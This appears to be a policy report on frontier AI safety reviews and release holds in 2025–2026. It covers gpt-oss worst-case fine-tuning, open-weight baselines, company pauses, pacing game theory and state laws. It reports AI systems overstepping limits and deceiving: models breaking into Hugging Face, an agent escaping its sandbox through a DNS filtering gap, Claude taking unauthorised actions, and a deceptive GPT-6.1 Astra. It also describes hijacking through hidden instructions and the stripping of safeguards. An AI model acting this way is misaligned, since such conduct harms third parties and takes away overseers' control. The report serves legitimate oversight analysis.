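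The main comparison was with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below the High level in its safety framework. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If even the altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should also fall below High.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Further result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Below the median PhD scientist at finding errors in published laboratory procedures |
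| SecureBio's biology tests | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser |
| Hacking challenges | Worse | Little or no gain from the extra training |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed completely without hints | No gain from the extra training |

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either area.

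In biology, the margin may have been small. METR (2025) describes o3 as close to the High threshold because it had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. It had not done so on the test on errors in laboratory procedures, so the conclusion depended heavily on that one skill. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to get better at it, and it still fell short of the experts.

The cybersecurity version mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Repeated attempts could make up for some of these failures. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching downloaded software for flaws could try that many times, but one attacking a live system would risk detection.

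Better agent software might also correct some of these mistakes, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they tested with fairly simple tools.

OpenAI had also tried to reduce the danger earlier by removing hazardous material from the training data and roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. In principle, such a safeguard is harder to undo than a refusal because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained without the halving, so the halving seems to have achieved little.

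### A delay of about three weeks

ActuIA reports that Altman attributed a June 2025 delay of OpenAI's gpt-oss to an unexpected technical breakthrough. On July 11, with the launch planned for the following week, he announced another delay for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Aidan Clark made the same point and that the company had set no new date.

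OpenAI released the models on August 5, so the second delay lasted about three weeks. Altman did not name the extra tests, and it isn't clear whether their results changed the models or the decision to release them. The delay shows that OpenAI was willing to miss a launch date it had set, at a time when Chinese developers were publishing strong open models.

### What the outside reviewers could influence

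OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. OpenAI says few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat such large training experiments, so it considered a review of the method more useful than asking outsiders to run their own version. SecureBio also tested the altered model.

The review was narrow. Reviewers could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The first draft of the study that METR received had preliminary results for o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether publishing the weights was a good idea. It also did not examine what might happen if, for example, a biology company retrained gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then published the result.

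The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports that it acted on 11. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, replaced an outdated virology test and created a new test from procedures that experts had never put online. OpenAI counts 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counts 8. OpenAI also lists 12 urgent recommendations, but METR marked only 6 of its own as urgent and the other reviewers made 5 recommendations in total, which gives at most 11.

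OpenAI only partly answered an urgent request from METR to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It first replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what they were. Without those thresholds, outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the level at which OpenAI would have required stronger safeguards.

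METR published its account on October 23, eleven weeks after OpenAI released the weights, so the report could only improve the review of a later model. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the text, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft study and the final one, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

### When each release raises the baseline

OpenAI also examined whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. This applies the marginal-risk argument to a release that nobody can reverse. At first the main comparison was with DeepSeek's R1, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally better. Partway through the review, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art.

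The comparison was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same extra training and so probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. But the newly released open models made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance over what was already available, though it was no less capable. Under this kind of test, a careful developer can make its model easier to approve by waiting for a less careful one to publish first.

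The problem grows when several developers use the same standard. Suppose the best open model scores 30 on a test of dangerous skills, serious harm becomes likely at 50, and reviewers consider any gain below 5 points insignificant. Five releases that each add 4 points would all pass, and together they would bring open models to 50. With a release every two months, this would take ten months. A fixed limit of 45 would stop the fourth release, which would score 46.

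Wallace and colleagues warn about this outcome and recommend also considering absolute risk. But competition makes a fixed limit harder to keep. If one developer stops at 45 and a rival publishes a model that scores 46, the first developer loses deployers and can argue that its own release would now add no risk.

The baseline has been rising. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking improved on earlier open-weight models. In April 2026, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the cyber capabilities of a Claude model only four months older, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

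Kimi K3 raised the baseline again a month later. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. But a developer that compared its next open model only with K3 could describe the same level of ability as nothing new.

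### What other developers have published about their tests

Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 covered areas such as coding. CAISI recorded no results from the company on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. In a hijacking attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. CAISI ran its own tests, but published the results three weeks after the weights were released.

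It found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten more technical tasks that asked it to develop working attacks. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. An article in Just Security, whose author favours action against Chinese developers, reports that one DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and scams.

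Unlike OpenAI's worst-case study, these government tests measured how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone. CAISI did not test a version without the model's built-in refusals, so it describes the results as a lower bound. A model that does well on such a test could still be dangerous after further training. Poor results don't necessarily show that a model is dangerous either, because a model that refuses little may lack dangerous skills.

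Moonshot offered access to K3 about ten days before it published the weights. A gap like this lets outsiders report problems while the developer can still hold the weights back. Four days before the planned publication date, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, released an assessment that found K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot published the weights on schedule, and there is no public sign that the assessment affected its decision.

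Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and promised the weights by the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral then trained the model for three more weeks, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Anyone who tested only the preview therefore tested a different model from the one people could download. Mistral advertises the final version's skill in defensive security, but attackers can use many of the same skills, so this measure of capability cannot replace a test of misuse.

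Amazon has published more about the safety of its hosted models. Its evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and includes expert testing and studies of how much the model helps people. Amazon says in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that it measures the maximum capability of Nova models and adds safeguards before deploying any that reach its danger thresholds. For an open-weight model like Ergo, those safeguards would have to keep working even when people try to remove them. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo with benchmarks that compare its coding, scientific and office work with other models' but do not measure what an attacker could do with it.

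A developer may have run tests without publishing the results. OpenAI had internal thresholds for High that METR learned about only by asking, and any developer may keep biology results private because they could help an attacker. But outsiders cannot tell a careful review from a superficial one when the results are private.

### Can outsiders repair a published model?

Supporters of open weights argue that publication is itself a form of review. In the letter they signed in July 2026, Nvidia and other companies concede that a developer cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that many independent researchers can find flaws, develop safeguards and improve the model over time, while a closed model may fail in ways nobody outside the company can detect.

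CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 supports part of this argument. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.ai to give it access.

Finding a fault is only half of a repair, however, because someone also has to install the corrected version. With ordinary open-source software, the people at risk usually run the program themselves and want the update. For AI models, it depends on the fault:

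| Fault | Who would have to install the repair | Can a repair after publication work? |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the deployer's rules or obeys instructions hidden in an email | A deployer who wants the repair | Usually |
| It makes factual errors or flatters users | A deployer, who may or may not notice | Often |
| It contains a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour | A deployer, once someone has found the trigger | Only if someone finds it before an attacker uses it |
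| It reveals private data from its training | Everyone who has a copy | No, because old copies still contain the data |
| It helps with weapons or cyberattacks | The attacker | No |

OpenAI found a fault of the first kind in gpt-oss, which was worse than o4-mini at following a deployer's rules when a user tried to override them. OpenAI disclosed this weakness when it published the weights, and pointed out that deployers could train the model to resist such attempts, which a company running a customer service chat has good reason to do.

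Attackers have no reason to install a fix that makes a model less useful for attacks. Outside reviewers must therefore check for dangerous capabilities before the weights are published. After that, they can only warn people about copies already in circulation.

A developer can cut off access only for its own customers, but these can include attackers, as OpenAI has reported of its hosted models. Krikorian is therefore too sweeping when he argues that this power is overrated because the attackers people worry about were never customers. His argument is stronger where comparable open models already exist, because an attacker who loses an account can download one of those instead.

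Outsiders can also reduce the harm without changing the model, by improving defenses against attacks that use it. This can work well in cybersecurity, where a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. It is much less reassuring in biology, where developing a new vaccine or a better system for screening orders of dangerous material can take months or years.

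## When have developers held a model back, and what did it cost them?

A safety review can protect the public only if the developer will miss a launch or stop a training run because of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so several times in 2026, sometimes withholding a finished model and sometimes interrupting work on the next one. These two choices affect competition differently.

### The holds of 2026

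| Announced | What stopped | For how long | Main reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's general release of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months, until a safer version came out | Skill at cyberattacks | Use by selected organisations |
| August 7 | OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra and some internal work with it | Released on September 3 | A possible Critical rating for cybersecurity | Work that met stricter security rules |
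| August 18 | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra | Smaller training runs and tests |
| September 1 | Some of Anthropic's training, and new product features | Not stated | Claude's unauthorised actions during tests | Other training |
| September 25 | OpenAI's training and testing of its latest models | 11 days | An agent that got out of its test environment | ChatGPT and the API |
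| September 28 | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, with GPT-6.2 Astra following on November 17 | Poor results in alignment tests | Work on later versions |
| November 30 | Anthropic's pre-training of its next model and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for pre-training, no stated end for releases | Security of the weights and alignment | Sale of current models |

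The table includes only decisions that companies made themselves for safety reasons. It leaves out June's withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which the US government imposed. It also leaves out delays to make a model more capable, such as OpenAI's first postponement of gpt-oss in 2025.

The Mythos case was closer to a staged release than a halt, because selected organisations could use the model from the start. When Anthropic released the safer version in June, Dianne Penn, one of its product heads, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

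In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. Astra came out 27 days later, but OpenAI had not published a planned launch date, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days were a delay.

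On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, on the models it planned to release next. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, it had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the new, more secure environments.

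On September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some work, though it was maintaining at the time that it did not need to pause its most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features.

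OpenAI paused training in September after a much smaller incident than the Hugging Face break-in. An agent searching for information in an isolated environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, and used it to reach a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff stepped in three minutes later. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also links the pause to agents' unexpected behaviour on government websites.

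OpenAI decided not to restart the training run that had produced the agent. It planned a new run with more alignment work, although the old run had already penalised this kind of escape. Abandoning a run wastes at least some of the computing power spent on it, so OpenAI probably lost more than 11 days of work because of the pause.

Three days after OpenAI announced that pause, Reuters reported that the company had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Those faults also make an agent a worse product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to withhold it too. Customers got GPT-6.2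 Astra on November 17, which was 17 to 47 days later than the planned October release.

Anthropic's latest delay did not follow an incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training from November to January and moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Eadicicco and Lotz, 2026) reports that it has also paused model launches. The pre-training delay could last longer than six weeks if Anthropic decides it needs more time.

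### Did the holds cost customers or revenue?

In August, OpenAI wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its November 30 post, *People must remain in control of the future*, said its pauses came "at a real competitive cost". These are the company's own assessments, and it has not published a figure. OpenAI also has a reason to stress the cost, because the same post argues for shared rules on the grounds that a developer holding back alone can fall behind competitors.

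Amodei similarly claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic only sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing, and that in some cases it had little choice.

Sales of GPT-6 Astra don't suggest that customers had left during the August hold. Eight days after the launch, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power. OpenAI still lost any extra sales Astra would have brought in during August. If the company earned $50 billion a year, Astra raised that by 10 percent and the hold delayed the launch by the full 27 days, the loss would be about $370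 million. The true figure could be much smaller, since OpenAI would have run short of computing power in August too.

Google kept releasing models during OpenAI's second pause and the weeks after it. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was its fourth in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. On October 28, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place in the company's ranking, although only selected users had access to it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month, so holding it back may have lost OpenAI a chance at first place. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-6.1 would have beaten Carbon, and by the time Neon came out, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places.

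OpenAI's revenue seems to have stalled in the same period. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026) that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI disputes this and says it is "rapidly growing". The shelved model could have contributed, but so could Google's new models, a shortage of computing power or ordinary competition from Anthropic. In August, the week OpenAI disclosed its first training pause, Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic was therefore already earning a great deal before the pause could have sent it many customers.

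Following the same deployers before, during and after a hold would give better evidence. Zhang and colleagues' OpenRouter data suggest that OpenAI could win back many of the deployers it lost, because deployers on OpenRouter tend to move to a better model within weeks. Large companies with long contracts may have been slower to leave OpenAI, but those that did leave would also be slower to return.

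Anthropic's delay is too recent for its cost to be assessed. Any effect on sales would appear only once customers would otherwise have had the postponed model. The company's stock market debut doesn't show the cost either, because Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the offering, which raised $81 billion according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

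An older case suggests that timing can matter more in a new market. Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but held it back to avoid starting an arms race. According to NDTV, Amodei later estimated that the world had gained a few months, and said the decision had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. ChatGPT introduced millions of people to chatbots, and many formed habits and saved conversations there. The few weeks' delay to GPT-6 Astra gave people less reason to switch to a rival, because it was a new version of a product they already used. Amodei's account is a guess, because Anthropic might have lost to ChatGPT even with an earlier start.

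A hold can also save a company money or help it keep staff. Several safety leaders at OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, had left by August. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman expected the shift towards safety to be costly but worthwhile, because it would maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

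### When two rivals would slow down together

If holding back alone is expensive, a developer would prefer its rivals to hold back too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would both hold back without a government forcing them.

Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits permanently. Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

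e^(αA − βB)

where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β, which is smaller, measures how much it loses from its rival's.

Two firms at the threshold can race, developing at full speed forever, or pace, advancing only as fast as the threshold rises. This example uses illustrative rates to show how they choose. A firm developing at full speed raises its own profit at a rate of 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 percent a year. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year.

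If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year until a disaster. If both pace, profits grow by 5 percent and there is no disaster. For each dollar of current annual profit, pacing is therefore worth 1 / (0.30 − 0.05) = $4.00. Racing is worth 1 / (0.30 − 0.10 + λ), where λ is the yearly rate of disaster above the threshold:

| Rate of disaster (λ) | Both race | Both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
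|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | $4.35 | $4.00 | Racing |
| 7% a year | $3.70 | $4.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 15% a year | $2.86 | $4.00 | Pacing |

The first boundary is a risk of 5 percent, which equals the growth each firm gives up when both slow down. If the risk is lower than that, racing is worth more, and either firm would abandon a joint slowdown.

Between 5 and 10 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 10 points of growth in its own profit, which is more than the risk it avoids. Each firm therefore does what it expects its rival to do. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing.

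When the risk is above 10 percent, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Only the leading firm's capability creates danger, so a leader can make both firms safe by slowing down until its rival catches up. At this level of risk, a leader at the threshold gains from doing so even if it knows its rival will never slow down.

Even when risk is high, the firms may not slow down if capability is already far above the threshold. They would have to pause until safety caught up, and during the pause they would lose growth and still be in danger. With these numbers, two equal firms would wait at most about 8 months if the risk were 7 percent and about 27 months if it were 15 percent. If safety research needed longer than that, they would keep racing.

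Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because firms that keep to the threshold can advance faster. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50, the two boundaries would fall to 2 and 4 percent. The firms in the first row of the table, which could only race before, could then pace.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

The threat that sustains pacing works only if a firm notices when its rival starts racing. In an extension of the model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms see each other's new models only at release, after a fixed lag. During the lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds.

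With the same numbers, at a risk of 6 percent a year, pacing is possible only if the lag is about 10 months or less. At 7 percent, the limit is about two years. At 10 percent or more, pacing is possible with any lag, because the danger alone discourages racing.

Holds like those of 2026 can widen the lag between a developer's internal and public models, because the developer keeps improving its next model while it spends longer reviewing the finished one. Its rivals then know less about its progress and have more reason to fear that it is pulling ahead. A developer can avoid this by disclosing what its internal models can do before it releases them. OpenAI recently published its perplexity scores, which measure how well its models predict text. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it hopes this will help establish a common measure of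 progress.

The extension assumes that a model can cause a disaster only after release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. If internal models are dangerous too, racing in secret is riskier for the firm that does it, but the public has less warning.

### How well the model fits 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had models near the top of the rankings in November, and Chinese developers were not far behind. A developer that slows down risks being overtaken by any of them, and a single developer that keeps racing can undermine an arrangement among the others to slow down.

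The danger is also less evenly shared than in the model. The July break-in harmed Hugging Face and forced OpenAI to stop much of its research, but it did not end Google's or Anthropic's profits. Incidents like this give the company responsible a strong reason to be careful and its rivals a weaker one. A catastrophe large enough to destroy the whole industry would fit the model better, but developers disagree about how likely that is, so they may disagree about whether the first, second or third row of the table applies to them.

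None of the companies openly made its hold depend on what a rival did. OpenAI acted on evidence about its own models, and Amodei presented Anthropic's November delay as a way to meet a higher standard. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September Altman had suggested a joint voluntary pause, which suggests that OpenAI was at least looking for the kind of cooperation the model describes. Still, the companies paused separately rather than agreeing to slow down together. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

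Google's run of releases doesn't show whether pacing was possible. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that has fallen behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and the leader waits for it. Google would therefore have had reason to hurry while it was behind, even if every developer was following that strategy. Nothing public suggests it slowed down after Carbon took first place, although a ranking of available models is weak evidence of the pace of research inside a company.

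### How the race continues without a release

A developer that withholds a finished model can still use it to build the next one. Suppose the next model would take 120 days of work with existing tools, and the new, unreleased model makes that work 1.5 times as fast:

| What the developer does | Days until the next model is ready |
|---|---|
| Holds back the release for 60 days but uses the model internally at once | 80 |
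| Waits 14 days before using it internally | 85 |
| Waits 60 days before using it internally | 100 |
| Stops all development for 14 days, then uses it internally | 94 |

A developer that withholds a model loses income and feedback from users, but it also saves the computing power that customers would have used. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, customers needed so much computing power that OpenAI had to turn away subscribers. If a developer uses the spare capacity for research, withholding a model could even speed up its progress.

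The 2026 holds differed in how much they slowed AI development. Limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations did not stop Anthropic from using it. OpenAI's pauses in August and September directly affected training and internal use, so they are better evidence that a developer will give up progress for safety. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the first.

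Anthropic's pre-training delay is harder to judge, because pre-training is only one stage of development. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pre-training some models. It would then have spent the following weeks on post-training anyway and would lose little by pausing. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. Moving more than 100 technical employees to other work is a clearer sacrifice, since they can't improve the next model's capabilities in the meantime.

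Lifland considers waiting before using a new model internally more promising than Anthropic's six-week delay, because even a complete stop to pre-training might achieve little if other research continued. Anthropic has agreed to try this. According to Lotz, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

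The argument for this rule is that a model which isn't ready for customers may not be ready to help build its successor either. It could introduce errors or hidden faults into the next model, and it would have access to the developer's code and computing power. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. A 14-day wait gives staff time to look for such problems before the model contributes to research.

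The wait covers only research on capabilities, so it would still allow internal use for safety work, but the boundary between the two is unclear. A model that finds bugs in a training program, for example, helps both the people studying alignment and those trying to make the next model stronger. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the frontier. A rival could not check from outside whether Anthropic had kept to the rule, but an evaluator with access to its internal systems might be able to. Amodei writes that the company has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee.

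## Which rules would give reviewers more time?

A company that delays a model on its own may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner. A law could remove that risk by holding every developer to the same rule. The rule could be a safety standard, which would let a developer release its model once it passed certain tests, however long that took. It could also be a waiting period, which would require a set number of days before release regardless of the test results.

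### A minimum standard

Qi favours a minimum standard. In the game with a 60 percent first-mover share, the first firm releases at time 0.72, when its model has a quality of 0.51. Suppose the law forbids any release below a quality of 0.93. Both firms reach this level at time 2.64, the best date for society if harm has a weight of 1. Neither can legally release earlier, so both release then and split the market.

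By the game's formulas, the firms also earn more under a standard because they no longer sacrifice quality to beat each other:

| Minimum quality | Date of first release | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.286 |
| 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.334 |
| 0.91 | 2.40 | 0.358 |
| 0.93 | 2.64 | 0.357 |

A real standard would be much harder to write, because a rule that only required a more capable model could make the danger worse. Regulators would have to specify, for example, how much help with a cyberattack a model may give when experts try to get around its safeguards. Qi points out that European bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for the technical standards under the EU's AI Act, and that a vague standard may in practice amount to a delay.

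A standard gives a developer a reason to help reviewers finish, because the developer can't release the model until they do. But the standard also gives the developer a reason to look for lenient reviewers or to train the model specifically to pass the tests. Both problems are smaller if someone else chooses the reviewers and the tests.

### A fixed wait

Qi concludes that requiring firms to wait 0.5 units of time between declaring a model finished and releasing it would backfire. Firms would declare their models finished 0.5 units earlier, at about 0.22, when quality is only 0.20. They would still release at 0.72, so the public would get a much worse model on the same day.

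This conclusion depends on the assumption that the model doesn't improve during the wait, just as a drug company can't reformulate a drug while regulators review it. Qi acknowledges that the wait would help if development could continue, with a release at 1.22 and a quality of 0.70.

However, the payoffs in the game don't support either prediction:

| During the wait | Qi's prediction | Result from the game's payoffs |
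|---|---|---|
| The model stays frozen | Declare at 0.22, release at 0.72, quality 0.20 | Declare at 0.72, release at 1.22, quality 0.51 |
| The model keeps improving | Release at 1.22, quality 0.70 | Declare at 0.22, release at 0.72, quality 0.51 |

If the model stays frozen during the wait, both firms' profits are delayed equally, so the wait doesn't change which date is best. No firm would declare as early as 0.22, because it would earn about 0.11, compared with 0.27 if it let its rival go first. If the firm can keep improving the model during the wait, it can declare at 0.22, and the wait then has no effect on the release.

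In practice, a developer could use the wait to improve a model's safeguards without changing its capabilities. OpenAI did this when SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra had stopped refusing some dangerous biology requests. If firms still declare at 0.72, any such improvement makes the release safer. If Qi is right that they would declare at 0.22, the harm from the weaker model, measured as (1 − q)², would rise from 0.24 to 0.64. New safeguards would then have to remove about 63 percent of the harm just to offset that increase.

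Regulators could reduce the incentive to declare early by starting the waiting period only when reviewers receive a nearly final model. Developers could fix safeguards without restarting the period, but would have to wait again if further training made the model more capable. Otherwise, a developer could submit a preview and release a stronger model, much as Mistral kept training Large 4 after its preview.

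China offers a possible test of these predictions. According to Qi, generative AI services there have had to pass a security assessment before deployment since August 2023, and officials had approved thousands of filings by October 2025. Comparing models from before and after the rule could show whether it made companies submit weaker ones, but Qi doesn't make this comparison.

### Making developers pay for harm

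A government could also charge developers for the expected harm of each release. In Qi's example with a 70 percent first-mover share, such a charge delays the first release from time 0.38 to 0.78 and recovers 54 percent of the welfare lost to the race. Firms still hurry because releasing first brings more customers.

Liability law has a similar effect, except that the developer pays only after someone has been hurt. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes and supports, Amodei argues that companies should remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they complied with every safety regulation. He also says liability alone is not enough. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent one.

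### What state laws require

Three American states have laws regulating frontier AI developers. The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force from | Main duties | Minimum testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
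| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | None |

California also requires large developers to publish a report by the time they launch a new frontier model. In it, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that gave evaluators three days could comply by reporting this truthfully.

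SB 53 can make a company's promise binding. If a developer's framework guarantees outside reviewers 20 working days, the state can penalise the developer for allowing only ten. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also avoid the risk of a penalty by never promising a number of days, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

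California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety requirements on frontier developers, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A less strict law, SB 53, followed a year later. Qi describes it as requiring disclosure but no testing of quality.

The Illinois audits could expose a company that regularly breaks its own testing rules. They are less useful for stopping a particular launch, because a developer that releases four to six models a year may have replaced a model before the auditor examines it. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a federal discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, also has sections on transparency, independent audits and whistleblowers.

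### The voluntary federal review

An executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 comes closer to setting a testing period. It encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before a release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts called for 90 days. Newsday reported that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological edge.

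Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the period that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate. But the order doesn't require developers to take part, and the government may vet a model for "up to" a month, so a review could be shorter. A developer that skips the review can launch weeks before one that takes part. The review therefore does little to reduce the advantage of going first, unless companies fear losing government business or goodwill if they refuse.

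The public knows little about how the review works. Semafor reported that officials finished the detailed framework by August 1, as the order required, and expected it to resemble evaluations already under way. The White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. On September 9, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked Trump to publish it (ARI, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't check how the government chooses models, what it tests or what happens if it finds a serious danger.

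On September 29, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan describes in detail. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

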